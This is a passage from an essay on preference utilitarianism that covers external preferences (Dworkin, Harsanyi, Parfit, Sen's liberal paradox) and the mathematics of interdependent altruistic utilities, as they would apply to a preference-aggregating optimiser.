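Preference utilitarianism seems to treat people as equals. Suppose a town can afford either a swimming pool or a theatre. If more people want the pool, the town builds it, unless those who want the theatre want it much more intensely. Nobody's taste gets extra weight because officials admire it. But Dworkin distinguishes personal preferences, which are for one's own enjoyment of goods or opportunities, from external preferences, which are about what goods and opportunities other people get. Many citizens who never swim may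 want the pool because they admire athletes, or because they think plays are immoral. If the town counts these preferences, a swimmer benefits from both her own preference and somebody else's preference on her behalf, which Dworkin calls a form of double counting.

Say the town has 100 residents, all with preferences of the same strength. Forty-five want to go to the theatre, 40 want to swim, and 15 would use neither building but prefer the pool because they admire athletes. If every preference counts, those 15 give the pool a majority of 55 to 45. If only personal preferences count, the theatre wins by 45 to 40.

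More is at stake in Dworkin's other example, where healthy racists want scarce medicine to go to a white patient rather than a Black patient who needs it more. Counting their preference would make a patient's chance of treatment depend on what other people think of him. Dworkin adds that leaving out external preferences would give utilitarians a reason to oppose laws against homosexuality, since they could no longer count the majority's disapproval in favour of such laws.

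Personal and external preferences can be hard to separate. A white student who wants white classmates has a preference about who he studies with, but he may have it only because he despises Black people. Dworkin thought no practical test could separate the two kinds of preference, and that where prejudice is widespread, no utilitarian argument for disadvantaging its victims can be fair. His solution was to give people rights that officials can't override by counting preferences.

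One reader objected that any argument for a welfare programme must rely on external preferences. In a reply printed in the New York Review of Books that July, Dworkin said that external preferences aren't bad in themselves, and that nobody could be a liberal without some. But he argued that a welfare programme must be justified either by personal preferences or directly by fairness, and that its popularity adds nothing to the case. An optimiser whose only input is people's preferences can't use this answer, because Dworkin's appeal to fairness holds even if most people don't care about fairness.

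### Sarah's admirers

In *Is There a Right to Pornography?* (1981), Dworkin described a community where many people love a woman called Sarah and want her preferences to count twice. Utilitarians would reject a constitution that gave Sarah's preferences double weight. But if they count her admirers' wishes, she will get much more than she otherwise would, and everyone else will get less.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart had objected that nobody's preference counts twice in such cases. Sarah's preferences count once and so do her admirers', and excluding the admirers' wishes for her would fail to treat the admirers as equals. Dworkin answered that preferences differ from votes, because someone who votes for Sarah's success has used up his vote, while someone who reports an extra preference keeps all his others at full strength.

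Whether that's true depends on the scale. Under range normalisation, an extra preference does weaken the others, because they all have to fit on the same 0-to-1 scale. Suppose an admirer cares equally about getting a new house for himself and getting one for Sarah. Each house is worth 0.5 to him, while a neighbour who cares only about his own house values it at 1. If the optimiser deletes the admirer's preference about Sarah, the admirer has half the neighbour's influence, and Hart's complaint is justified. The optimiser can avoid this by deleting external preferences before setting the scale.

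Dworkin also argued that counting some external preferences is contradictory. Suppose a Nazi wants Jews to have fewer of their preferences satisfied because of who they are. A utilitarian may say that he can count this preference without accepting the theory behind it. Dworkin replies that utilitarianism is itself a theory of justice, on which everyone's preferences have an equal claim. Officials who accept utilitarianism have a duty to oppose the Nazi's theory, so they can't also have a duty to work as hard to satisfy his preference as they would any other.

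*External Preferences and Liberal Equality* (1994) questions whether this is a contradiction. If the Nazi's preference won the count, it would win on utilitarian grounds, and that would undermine his claim that his own theory is the true one. This seems right, because a utilitarian can satisfy someone's preference while thinking that the reasons behind it are false. But the objection about equality doesn't depend on a contradiction, because even in a consistent count, Jews will do worse the more other people hate them.

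### Leaving out malice

In his 1977 essay "Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour", Harsanyi excluded a narrower set of preferences, the clearly antisocial ones, such as those based on sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He thought that our moral commitments to other people rest on goodwill, and that goodwill towards one person can't oblige us to help him hurt another. In his view, a malicious person still belongs to the moral community, but his hostile preferences don't count.

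Some preferences about other people are kind. In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* (1992), Harsanyi says that parents who make great sacrifices for their children presumably do so mainly for the children's happiness, and only secondarily for their own. He regards such desires as genuinely altruistic, and uses them as evidence that people want more than pleasant experiences for themselves. So he would count the preferences of Sarah's admirers, which Dworkin wants to exclude.

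The usual objection is that excluding malice requires a moral test that preferences alone don't supply. Harsanyi had already replaced people's actual preferences with informed ones. A man with pneumonia who asks for the wrong drug has an informed preference for the right one, because he wants to recover. The optimiser can therefore correct his request without judging his aims. But a sadist may know exactly what his victim feels and enjoy it for that reason. More information won't remove his preference, so an optimiser that ignores it must be treating it as bad.

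In *Preference Satisfaction and the Good* (2001), the philosopher Michael Philips raises a similar problem for theories that count only rational preferences. He argues that if some preferences are badly aimed, there must be better and worse things to aim at. He also asks why, if we can defend rationality as good, we can't do the same for happiness, humour or the development of one's talents. We can ask Harsanyi the same question about these goods if he defends goodwill as good.

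Harsanyi has an answer, because on his view goodwill is the reason for counting other people's preferences at all. This explains why he singles out malice and not, say, a lack of musical taste. But it also means his optimiser starts from a moral commitment as well as a list of what people want. The commitment matters in borderline cases. If Ben resents Clara's inherited fortune, the optimiser has to decide whether he is envious or has a sincere view about justice.

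### What people want and what is good for them

Another reason some philosophers ignore external preferences is that satisfying them doesn't benefit the person who has them. Ben may want his sister not to suffer, even if he would never hear about it. Her suffering would be bad from his point of view but not bad for him. We can score an outcome for Ben by how much he prefers it or by how well his own life goes in it. The two scores will always agree only if Ben is entirely selfish. An optimiser whose goal is to benefit people may add up the second kind of score.

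Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, imagines meeting a stranger with an apparently fatal disease and strongly wanting him to be cured. They never meet again, and the stranger later recovers without Parfit knowing. If a person's life goes better whenever any of their desires is fulfilled, the recovery makes Parfit's life go better. Parfit finds this implausible, so he considers the Success Theory, which counts only a person's desires about their own life.

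The Success Theory can still count things a person never finds out about. If Parfit wants people not to deceive him, secret deception is bad for him. But a parent in exile who merely wants his children's lives to go well isn't worse off if an avalanche kills one of them without his knowledge. He would be worse off if he had tried to give them a good start and their lives went badly because of his mistakes, since he wanted to be a successful parent and wasn't one.

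The exile might reply that he wants to live the life of someone whose children do well. Parfit answers that this isn't really a desire about the exile's own life. When Parfit cuts his cheek shaving, it becomes true of Confucius that he lived on a planet where one more cheek was later cut, but nothing has happened to Confucius.

The stranger's case also matters when we add up different people's preferences. Suppose two patients have the same disease and there is one dose of medicine. Fifty people once met the first patient and still wish him well, though they will never learn what happens to him. Nobody thinks about the second patient. An optimiser that counts every preference will treat the first patient and let the second die, because nobody else has a preference about whether the second lives.

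Philosophers have also used self-sacrifice to argue for a restriction. Overvold (1980), in *Self-interest and the Concept of Self-sacrifice*, discusses theories that identify a person's self-interest with what he most wants to do when he is fully informed. An act of self-sacrifice must be voluntary, informed, and not in the person's own interest. But a person who acts voluntarily does what he most wants, in Overvold's broad sense of "want", which covers every motive, including duty. If he is also informed, these theories imply that the act is in his interest, which makes self-sacrifice impossible by definition. In Overvold's example, a father gives up his life so that the insurance money will put his four sons through college, and these theories imply that he has done what is best for himself.

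Overvold's solution is to count a desire towards someone's self-interest only if its object logically requires that person to exist at the time. The father's wish to eat a good meal passes this test, but his wish for his sons to get an education fails because they can study whether or not he is alive.

Richard Brandt, whose theory was one of Overvold's targets, came to agree that some desires don't add to a person's welfare. But his later *Overvold on Self-Interest and Self-Sacrifice* (1991) calls this particular restriction counterintuitive. In *Preferentism and Self-Sacrifice* (2011), Heathwood argues that no restriction is necessary. He compares the father's two possible lives by how many desires the father has and satisfies in each, allowing for their strength, rather than by which life he prefers at the moment of choice. The longer life contains decades of satisfied desires, so the father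 does give up something better for himself. Heathwood can therefore count every desire, including desires about one's children or one's favourite team. If someone badly wants his team to win tonight and it does, Heathwood thinks things have gone well for him in at least that respect.

This dispute doesn't settle what the optimiser should do. Someone could agree with Parfit that the stranger's recovery doesn't benefit the person who wanted it, and still think that person's desire gives the optimiser a reason to bring it about. To count only preferences about people's own lives, the optimiser would have to aim at people's welfare instead of what they want.

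### Prude, Lewd and the book

Sen's liberal paradox shows what can go wrong when people have preferences about each other's private choices. In his example, there is one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, and either Prude reads it, Lewd reads it, or nobody does.

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | nobody reads | Prude reads | Lewd reads |
| Lewd | Prude reads | Lewd reads | nobody reads |

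Prude would rather suffer through the book himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would like to read it, but he would rather Prude had to read it.

Most liberals would say that each man may decide what he himself reads. If the choice is between Prude reading and nobody reading, Prude decides, and nobody reads. If it's between Lewd reading and nobody reading, Lewd decides, and he reads. As Futility Closet's *The Liberal Paradox* (2020) explains, a planner who respects both rights must rank Lewd reading above nobody reading, and nobody reading above Prude reading. So Lewd gets the book. But both men would rather Prude had it. If the planner also follows this shared preference, the ranking goes round in a circle:

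Prude reads ≻ Lewd reads ≻ nobody reads ≻ Prude reads

Whichever option the planner picks, there is another that the planner ranks higher.

Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, proved that the problem isn't peculiar to this story. Suppose a rule has to work whatever people's preferences are, always follows unanimous preferences, and lets each of two people settle the choice between some pair of options. The first person decides between x and y, and the second between z and w. Let their rankings be:

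- First person: w ≻ x ≻ y ≻ z
- Second person: y ≻ z ≻ w ≻ x

If everyone else also prefers w to x and y to z, the rule must rank them that way too. The first person's right puts x above y, and the second person's right puts z above w. Together these give x ≻ y ≻ z ≻ w ≻ x, which is another circle. The proof for two pairs that share an option works the same way, as in the case of the book.

An optimiser that adds utilities never goes round in a circle, because each option gets a single total. With positive weights, it also follows every unanimous preference. So in Sen's example it must break one of the two rights. To see how, give both men a utility of 0 if nobody reads the book:

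| | Prude | Lewd | Sum | Sum without external preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody reads | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Prude reads | −0.4 | 1 | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| Lewd reads | −1 | 0.4 | −0.6 | 0.4 |

Under the full sum, Prude gets the book, although he would rather nobody read it, because Lewd's pleasure at the thought of Prude reading it outweighs Prude's wish to be left alone. The last column leaves out each man's preferences about whether the other reads the book. Prude still loses 0.4 if he has to read it and Lewd still gains 0.4 if he can, so the order of the options is reversed and Lewd gets the book.

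Removing external preferences protects private choices in general. If two outcomes differ only in what Lewd reads, only his personal preferences can distinguish them, so any sum that gives him a positive weight will rank the one he prefers higher. The drawback is that the restricted optimiser gives the book to Lewd when both men want Prude to have it. It satisfies the Pareto principle for people's edited preferences but violates it for their actual ones.

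The two men could reach the outcome they agree on by making a deal, which may be a reason to respect their agreement even though each is meddling in the other's life. The philosopher Allan Gibbard proposed in 1974 that people can waive a right when using it would leave them with something they like less. If Prude insists on not reading, Lewd will use his own right to read, which is what Prude wants least. So Prude waives his right and reads the book. On this view, people's external preferences can affect how they use their own rights, but nobody else may use those preferences to override the rights.

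### Hopes for a child

The restriction also excludes wishes that nobody would call meddling. Suppose a father hopes that his daughter will care about learning. She would do equally well at either of two schools, but at one she would come to love books and at the other football. An optimiser that counts only preferences about one's own life would rank the schools equally. Counting the father's hope would break the tie without making anyone worse off, so ignoring it seems harsh.

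The case for ignoring Mia's father's hope is stronger if the school with the books has only one place left and a boy called Leo wants it too. Mia would gain 0.6 from the place and Leo 0.7. Leo is an orphan, and nobody has any hopes for him, so nothing is added to his 0.7. If her father's hope adds 0.2 to Mia's 0.6, she gets the place by 0.8 to 0.7. Dworkin complained about this unfairness, which arises here without any ill will.

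How much of the father's hope is excluded depends on whose criterion is used. Parfit's Success Theory counts his wish to be a successful parent, so if he tries to make Mia curious and fails through his own mistakes, that's a loss to him, even if she loses interest only after his death. On Overvold's test, Mia's love of learning never counts towards her father's interest, because she could have it when he no longer exists. On Dworkin's distinction between personal and external preferences, the father's hope is mostly external. But if he is also looking forward to reading with her in the evenings, part of it is personal, and he may not be able to say how much.

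The results are similar for a wish that people want to be smarter. Ben's wish that he himself wanted to be smarter counts, because it's about his own life, but Ruth's wish that Ben wanted to be smarter doesn't. Ruth cares only about what her neighbours want, so she has no preferences left once the optimiser removes her external ones. The same is true of Dorothy in Tomasik's example, so under the restriction Chris can build as many domino towers as he likes. Dworkin could say that Ruth and Dorothy still have an equal claim to anything they might want for themselves, though that may not console people who care mainly about causes.

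### Counting everything, or letting people object

Tomasik argues for counting all preferences from a version of the Golden Rule. He ultimately wants his own preferences to be satisfied, so he thinks the nicest way to treat others is to satisfy theirs. An optimiser that counts only some of what people want may do things for their benefit that they would all have asked it not to do.

Suppose Ben cares about his own enjoyment but cares twice as much about Ruth's, while Ruth here cares only about her own. The optimiser can give them 4 units of enjoyment each, or give 7 to Ruth and none to Ben. Ben's utility is 4 + 2 × 4 = 12 in the first case and 2 × 7 = 14 in the second, so he prefers the second, as does Ruth, who gets 7 instead of 4. But the restricted optimiser compares 8 units of enjoyment with 7 and chooses the first, though both prefer the second. Ben wants to be generous to Ruth, not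 to interfere as Prude and Lewd do, but the restriction excludes his preference anyway.

The worst consequences of counting every preference arise when many people share a cruel wish. Suppose two million sadists on distant planets each want a certain man to suffer. They will never find out whether he does, and his suffering raises each sadist's utility by only 0.001. If it lowers his own utility by 1,000, their total gain of 2,000 outweighs his loss. Harsanyi's exclusion would protect him, and so would removing all external preferences.

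A commenter on LessWrong suggested a compromise that he admitted was inelegant. The optimiser would drop a preference about another person only if that person would choose to veto it. The man would veto the sadists' preferences, while Ruth would let Ben's generosity count. The veto must apply only to preferences about how someone else's life goes, because otherwise an attacker could veto his victim's wish not to be attacked by him.

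The veto also separates two cases that the other rules treat alike. In the town that had to choose between a pool and lectures, the lectures would make Ben and Cara want to be smarter. In one version they wished this for each other, and in the other only Ruth wished it for them.

| What the optimiser counts | Ben and Cara wish it for each other | Only Ruth wishes it |
|---|---|---|
| Every preference | lectures, 2.2 to 2 | lectures, 2.6 to 2 |
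| Only preferences about one's own life | pool, 2 to 1.6 | pool, 2 to 1.6 |
| Every preference its subject wouldn't veto | lectures, 2.2 to 2 | pool, 2 to 1.6 |

In the first version, neither of them has a reason to use the veto. If Ben vetoed Cara's wish for him, the total for the lectures would fall to 1.9 and the town would build the pool, which he likes less. In the second version, both prefer the pool and would veto Ruth's wish. So the optimiser puts on the lectures if the people the lectures would change are in favour, and otherwise builds the pool.

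It isn't always clear what someone "would veto". If Prude and Lewd each veto the other's wish without thinking ahead, Lewd gets the book, as he does when the optimiser removes all external preferences. But Lewd never loses by using his veto, so Prude can work out that Lewd will use it. If Prude then lets Lewd's wish stand, the total is 0.6 for Prude reading and 0.4 for Lewd reading, so Prude gets the book, which he prefers to Lewd getting it. Prude therefore won't use his veto if he thinks ahead, just as he would waive his right on Gibbard's proposal.

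The proposal doesn't change Sarah's case, because she has no reason to veto her admirers' wishes. It doesn't help Leo either if only Mia can veto her father's hope. We could let Leo veto it too, because he would lose his place at the school if it counted. But then someone could veto almost any wish about who gets something scarce, and for scarce goods the optimiser would again count only what people want for themselves. That might not be a bad result. The father's hope would count when it affected only Mia's schooling, but not when Leo needed the place.

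## When people's utilities depend on one another

An optimiser that counts preferences about other people can run into a circular calculation. Suppose Ruth wants Ben to get whatever he wants, and Ben wants the same for her. The optimiser needs Ben's utility for an outcome to work out Ruth's, and Ruth's to work out Ben's. It can't add up their utilities because neither has a definite value. The town with the pool and the lectures avoided this problem because Ben and Cara each cared about what the other wanted, not about the other's utility. But wanting other people to get what they want is a very common kind of goodwill.

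### Solving for everyone at once

Let pᵢ be the utility that person i gets from her own life, and let aᵢⱼ be the weight she gives to person j's utility. Her total utility is

uᵢ = pᵢ + aᵢ₁u₁ + … + aᵢₙuₙ,

where aᵢᵢ = 0, since she already counts her own life in pᵢ. If we put the weights in a matrix A, with one row for each person, the equations for the whole group are

u = p + Au.

With only Ruth and Ben, whose weights for each other are a and b, we can substitute Ben's equation into Ruth's and get

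u(Ruth) = (p(Ruth) + a × p(Ben)) ÷ (1 − ab).

If both weights are 0.5, and an outcome gives Ruth 3 units from her own life and Ben none from his, then Ruth's total is 3 ÷ 0.75 = 4 and Ben's is 2. These totals are consistent, because 4 = 3 + 0.5 × 2 and 2 = 0 + 0.5 × 4.

We can reach the same answer in steps. Ruth's 3 units raise Ben's utility by 1.5, which raises Ruth's by 0.75, which raises Ben's by 0.375, and so on. Ruth's total is 3 + 0.75 + 0.1875 + …, which approaches 4. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Taking into account another’s preferences* compared these terms to reflections in a pair of mirrors and pointed out that their sum becomes huge when ab is close to 1. With weights of 0.99 each, Ruth's 3 units would give her a total of about 151.

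For a larger group, the sum of all the echoes is p + Ap + A²p + …. If it converges, it equals (I − A)⁻¹p, where I is the matrix with ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. *Systems of Benevolent Utility Functions* (Bergstrom 1999) examines when equations like these give people unique utilities, and shows that the theory of matrices with a "dominant diagonal" covers the well-behaved cases, including endless chains of parents and children. If nobody wishes anybody harm, the dominant-diagonal condition is that we can rescale people's utilities so that each person's weights for the others sum to less than 1. The echoes then die away, the equations have exactly one solution, and nobody's utility falls when somebody's own life improves.

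The freedom to choose scales matters. A mother may give her son's utility a weight of 5 while he gives hers only 0.1. If we multiply all his utilities by 7, the same attitudes correspond to weights of about 0.71 and 0.7, so the pair meets the condition. (For two people, the test is whether the product of their weights is less than 1, and rescaling never changes that product.) Because the individual weights do change with the scale, "Ruth gives Ben's utility a weight of 0.5" has no meaning until we normalise the utilities. Dziewulski and Woźny (2026) similarly point out in *On pure altruism* that if an altruist's preferences depend on another person's utility, replacing that person's utility function with another that represents the same preferences can change what the altruist prefers.

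### Lovers and other failures

Demski imagines two lovers, Avery and Briar, who care only about each other. Neither gets any utility from their own life, and each gives the other's utility a weight of 1, so their utilities must be equal. Both could be 5 or both could be −40, whatever happens to them. Their preferences don't help an optimiser choose between sending them to Venice and sending them to prison, because each wants only what the other wants.

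Reducing the weights to 0.99 gives a unique solution, but it isn't useful because both utilities are 0 in every outcome. Giving the lovers some pleasures of their own doesn't help if the weights stay at 1. If each gets 1 unit from their own life, Avery's utility must be 1 more than Briar's, and Briar's must be 1 more than Avery's, which is impossible.

*Games of Love and Hate* (Ray and Vohra 2020) takes that last example from the economist David Pearce and adds others. If each person's utility is the square root of the other's, both can have 0 or both can have 1, so the same couple leading the same lives may both be miserable or both be happy. Now suppose each person's utility is what they get from their own life plus twice the other's utility. If both get 3 from their own lives, the only solution is −3 each, because 3 + 2 × (−3) = −3. If both get 6, the only solution is −6 each. This is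 absurd, because two people who are fond of each other can't both become worse off just because both their lives improve. Pearce noticed that no plausible process would lead them there. If one person's own life got worse by 1, the other's utility would fall by 2, the first person's would fall by a further 4, and the losses would keep growing.

So before the optimiser adds up people's utilities, it has to check that the solution is unique and that it rises when people's lives get better. Most real groups would probably meet both conditions, since few people care about others' satisfaction as much as their own.

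### Primus and his siblings

Demski doubts that an optimiser should use these totals even when they exist. He imagines five siblings: Primus, Secundus, Tertius, Quartus and Quintus. Each gives every other sibling's utility a weight of 0.1, except Primus, who gives each of the others 0.2. Each sibling's weights sum to less than 1, so their utilities have definite values.

Suppose the optimiser adds the five totals equally. Let w be the weight that Primus's own life gets in that sum, and v the weight that each other sibling's own life gets. An extra unit for Primus adds 1 to the sum directly. It also works like an extra 0.1 in the life of each of the other four, and each of those is worth v. The same reasoning for Secundus gives a second equation:

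w = 1 + 4 × 0.1 × v

v = 1 + 0.2 × w + 3 × 0.1 × v

The solution is w ≈ 1.77 and v ≈ 1.94. If a treat would be worth 1 to Primus and 0.95 to Secundus, the optimiser gives it to Secundus, because 0.95v ≈ 1.84 is greater than w ≈ 1.77. Primus would have enjoyed it more and, despite his affection, would rather have had it himself.

The other siblings also give Primus's own life less weight than one another's. When we solve the equations, Tertius gives Secundus's own life a weight of about 0.176 and Primus's only 0.161, because anything good for Secundus also pleases Primus, whom Tertius cares about. If Primus gave each sibling a weight of c instead of 0.2, his own life would count 1.1 ÷ (1 + c) times as much as each of theirs. It counts about 8% less than theirs when c is 0.2, and would count 10% more if he cared about nobody (c = 0).

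Demski thinks it's wrong for more altruistic people to lose out like this. In the extreme case, a perfectly selfish person would become a kind of utility monster, whom everybody else helps and who does nothing in return. Primus also has a bad incentive, because he could get more weight by training himself not to care. Even judged by his present, loving preferences, he would never lose by this and would sometimes gain, since he values his own life 3.5 times as much as any sibling's.

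One reader didn't see a problem and thought that if the aim is to satisfy the group's preferences as far as possible, the optimiser should give Primus's own life less weight, because he gets more satisfaction than the others do from seeing his siblings helped. The reader agreed that this could create bad incentives, but thought an agent should deal with incentives when deciding how to act, not by changing what it values.

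Demski answered that he thinks of utilitarianism as the natural end point of forming coalitions. If a coalition averages its utility function with each newcomer's, later members get a bigger share, so people have a reason to join late. The coalition can fix this by recalculating an equal average of all its members' utilities whenever somebody joins. But if a newcomer already cares about the members, her utility function partly consists of theirs, and the new average dilutes her original wants a second time. Demski wants rules that are fair to the person she was before she became an altruist. The reader was happy to reward people who adopt the coalition's values as a strategy, but saw no reason to reward those who simply have them.

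I think this disagreement comes down to what the sum is for.

If the optimiser adds up people's utilities because satisfying people is good, Primus has no complaint. Everyone's total counts equally, and his siblings' lives count for more than his only because he loves them more than they love him. But if the sum is supposed to be a deal that people would agree to, he has contributed more than the others and received less, so the next person in his position will hesitate to agree.

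Demski suggests instead that each person's goodwill should cover only what others get from their own lives. Primus would want Secundus to do well, but wouldn't automatically want the same for Secundus's friends. Each sibling then gives Primus's own life the same 0.1 as anyone else's, which removes Tertius's bias. Some of the optimiser's bias remains, because Primus still gives the others' lives more weight than they give his. To give everyone equal weight, the optimiser has to leave out goodwill altogether, which is Dworkin's restriction to personal preferences.

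| What the optimiser adds | Weight of Primus's own life | Weight of each other sibling's |
|---|---|---|
| Total utilities | 1.77 | 1.94 |
| Own lives, plus goodwill towards others' own lives | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Own lives only | 1 | 1 |

With only two people, the first two methods lead to the same choices, because the echoes multiply everything by the same factor, 1 ÷ (1 − ab). The methods can lead to different choices when there are friends of friends.

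Decision analysts have had a similar argument. Simon, Saari and Keller (2020) report in *Interdependent Altruistic Preference Models* that Bell and Keeney advised altruists to consider only what others get from their own outcomes, to avoid double counting and endless comparisons. Simon and colleagues reply that the comparisons needn't be endless, because the equations have a solution under a few basic conditions. They also think that someone who respects another person's preferences should respect all of them, including the altruistic ones. This describes well what Ruth wants for Ben. It doesn't settle whether an optimiser should then add Ruth's total to Ben's, and Primus's case is a reason to hesitate.

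### Updating again and again

A contributor to LessWrong described a case in which an altruist's original preferences are replaced by someone else's. A man who can rewrite his own utility function accepts preference utilitarianism. He values outcome A at 3 and outcome B at 6. His neighbour, who isn't a utilitarian, values A at 10 and B at 5. He adopts the average of their utilities, which is 6.5 for A and 5.5 for B. But now his preferences have changed, so it seems he should average again, which gives 8.25 and 5.25. Each round halves the distance between his utilities and hers, so his converge on hers.

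Being in the majority doesn't protect the utilitarians. If 99 of them keep averaging and one neighbour refuses, the gap between them and the neighbour shrinks by only 1% a round, but it eventually disappears. If two people refuse, the 99 converge on the average of those two. The contributor thought this was a strong argument against utilitarianism, since one stubborn person could impose her preferences on a whole society, and compared it with Bernard Williams's objection that utilitarianism alienates people from their own projects.

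This doesn't happen in the equation u = p + Au, because p stays fixed while u adjusts. The man in the puzzle overwrites his p each time. A reader suggested that people can distinguish what they want for themselves from what they want for others, so the man could keep using his original numbers. The contributor replied that 3 and 6 are no more selfish than 6.5 and 5.5, and that after the first update the original numbers no longer represent anyone's actual preferences.

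That reply works if the man really has changed his own preferences, because an optimiser that counts only present preferences then has no others of his to count. But preference utilitarianism requires him only to act on the average, not to want it. Someone who votes for the restaurant that most of her friends like can still prefer another one, and her friends should count that preference again next week. Harsanyi's distinction between a person's own preferences and her moral ones allows for this. The puzzle is more worrying in the case of a machine that is designed to adopt its users' values and then counts its own values as one more input.

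### Goodwill in a budget

Public agencies often ask people how much they would pay for a project and compare the total with the cost. Including goodwill toward others makes a big difference to the total. *Benefit-Cost in a Benevolent Society* (Bergstrom, 2004) cites a survey in Greensboro, North Carolina, in which people said they would pay about five times as much to reduce a hazard for everyone in the state as to reduce it for themselves alone.

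His own example is smaller. Alice and Bob, who are fond of each other but keep separate budgets, can rent a larger apartment for an extra $250 a month. It has a study that only Alice would use and a lounge that only Bob would use. Each would pay $100 a month for their own room and another $50 for the other to have theirs. The apartment looks worth renting if this goodwill is counted, since the benefits total $300, but not if it is left out, since they then total $200.

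Suppose they take it and split the rent. Alice pays $125 for a study worth $100 to her, so she loses $25. Bob also loses $25, and since Alice cares half as much about his gains and losses as about her own, his loss makes her feel another $12.50 worse off. The same is true of Bob. Both regret the move, because the $300 included the pleasure each takes in the other's room but not the regret each feels about the other's rent. They should move only if the extra rent is below $200.

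The result changes if Alice cares whether Bob has a lounge, rather than whether he gets what he wants overall. Perhaps she thinks everyone should have a room to relax in. In that case, his rent doesn't reduce her $50.

| What Alice cares about | Her study | Her rent | Her concern for Bob | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob's satisfaction | +100 | −125 | ½ × (100 − 125) = −12.50 | −37.50 |
| Bob's having a lounge | +100 | −125 | +50 | +25 |

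If Bob feels the same way about her study, both gain from the move, and $300 was the right figure after all. If half of each person's $50 is for the room itself and half is for the other's satisfaction, the most they should pay falls in between, at $240. The economist Michael Jones-Lee found that when people care specifically about one another's safety, the right measure of benefit also lies between the total without goodwill and the total with it.

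Asked what she would pay for the apartment, Alice answers $150 whether she cares about Bob's satisfaction or about his having a lounge. The analyst can find out which by telling her that Bob will pay the same amount as she does. Her answer then drops to $100 if she cares about his satisfaction, but stays at $150 if she cares about his having a lounge.

Bergstrom argued in 1982 that an analyst can leave out people's concern for one another's satisfaction, and the later paper sets out the conditions under which this holds. One direction is easy to show. If people's benefits to themselves add up to more than the cost, we can divide the cost so that everyone pays less than their own benefit is worth. Everyone's own life then improves, and if nobody wishes anyone ill, everyone's total utility rises too.

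The other direction can fail. Suppose now that Alice doesn't care about Bob, but Bob is rich and values a dollar's worth of benefit to her at $1.20. A project that costs $100 would be worth $90 to her. If Bob pays for it, he gains 1.2 × 90 − 100 = $8 and Alice gains too, even though the project's benefits without goodwill are less than its cost. But Bob would gain $20 if he gave her the $100 instead. Bergstrom therefore starts from a situation in which, judged by everyone's full preferences, no transfer of money could make someone better off without making anyone else worse off. He also assumes that extra consumption never becomes more valuable as people get more of it, and that extra units of the public good never get cheaper to provide. Then, if the benefits of a little more of the good, without goodwill, are less than its cost, no increase in it can please everyone. Even under these conditions,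 a test of one large project can give the wrong answer.

So this kind of goodwill can affect who should get things, as it did with Primus, but it usually doesn't affect which things are worth their cost. Concern for the content of someone's preferences works like Alice's concern about the lounge. If Ruth would pay $50 for Ben to want to be smarter, his share of the bill for the lectures doesn't reduce that $50 unless paying it makes him less curious. An optimiser that counts her wish at all has to include the $50 when it compares the lectures' benefits with their cost.

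Ray and Vohra prove a related result about private choices. Suppose each person makes a choice about her own life, and others care about that choice only through the utility it gives her. Suppose also that everyone's utilities have definite values, even when we hold some people's fixed, and vary continuously with one another. Then if nobody can do better by changing only her own choice, no other set of choices is better for somebody and at least as good for everyone else. This holds whether people love or hate each other. Leaving Prude and Lewd to decide what each of them read led to an outcome that both wanted to change, because each cared about who read the book. That could not have happened if they had only wished each other happy, or only wished each other miserable.

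### When wants depend on wants

People's preferences can also depend on other people's preferences. Suppose Clara prefers tea to coffee if and only if Ben does, and Ben prefers tea if and only if Clara doesn't. If Clara prefers tea, then Ben doesn't, so Clara doesn't either. If she doesn't, then Ben does, so she does too. No pair of preferences fits both rules. Two people who copy each other have the opposite problem, as the lovers do, because they could both prefer tea or both prefer coffee.

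Dziewulski and Woźny describe a parent by a rule that derives the parent's preferences from a child's. A conformist parent copies the child's ranking, a contrarian reverses it, and an egocentric parent ignores it. They study influence in one direction only, so no circle can arise, and leave the two-way case to later work. If Clara is a conformist and Ben is a contrarian, her ranking must match his, and his must be the reverse of hers. The only ranking that equals its own reverse is complete indifference, so the two are consistent only if neither cares what they drink. The first version of the tea case rules out even this, because Ben's rule makes him prefer tea when Clara is indifferent.

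Preferences that influence one another gradually cause less trouble. Suppose the strength of Clara's preference for tea is 1 plus half of Ben's, and Ben's is minus half of Clara's. Then Clara's is 0.8 and Ben's is −0.4, so she prefers tea and he mildly prefers coffee. If preferences vary continuously with one another and stay within fixed limits, L. E. J. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees at least one solution, though there may be several. The original pair has no solution because the slightest change in Clara's attitude can reverse Ben's.

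The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer avoid the circle by making each person's preferences depend on everyone's types, where a type covers a person's observable characteristics and personality. Clara might prefer tea with an easygoing companion and coffee with a rebel. Once we know both types, we know what both people prefer, so a pair whose rules contradict each other can't appear in the model. This keeps the theory consistent, but it doesn't specify what an optimiser should do if it encounters such a pair.

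Real people like this would probably keep changing their minds. If Clara and Ben each respond to what the other wanted the day before, their preferences repeat every four days, and each prefers tea on two of those days. An optimiser could serve each of them what they want that morning, or stock equal amounts of tea and coffee. But it would be predicting their preferences, because they have no settled utilities to add.

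Ruth's wish that Ben want to be smarter doesn't have this problem, because his wants don't have to refer to hers. Even if Ben is a rebel who wants to be smarter only when Ruth doesn't wish it, there is a consistent answer, in which Ruth wishes it and Ben doesn't want to be smarter. They would have the tea drinkers' problem only if Ruth also wished it exactly when Ben wanted it.

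## Satisfying wants or changing them

Clara's taste for tea shifted because Ben's did. An optimiser can also shift people's tastes, which may be easier than giving them what they want. Wei Dai's *The Preference Utilitarian’s Time Inconsistency Problem* takes up a question that a member of a utilitarian web forum asked in 2007: if preference utilitarians want people's preferences to match the universe, why don't they change the preferences instead of the universe? A satisfied want adds the same amount to the total whether someone changed the world or the want.

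### Two ways to satisfy a want

Alexandra Zinke points out in *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)* that we can satisfy a preference by changing either the world or the preference. If Ann has a banana and wants an apple, we can bring her an apple or get her to prefer the banana. Changing her preference sounds perverse, and persuading a starving man to want to die, rather than feeding him, sounds worse. But Zinke gives two cases in which changing the preference seems right.

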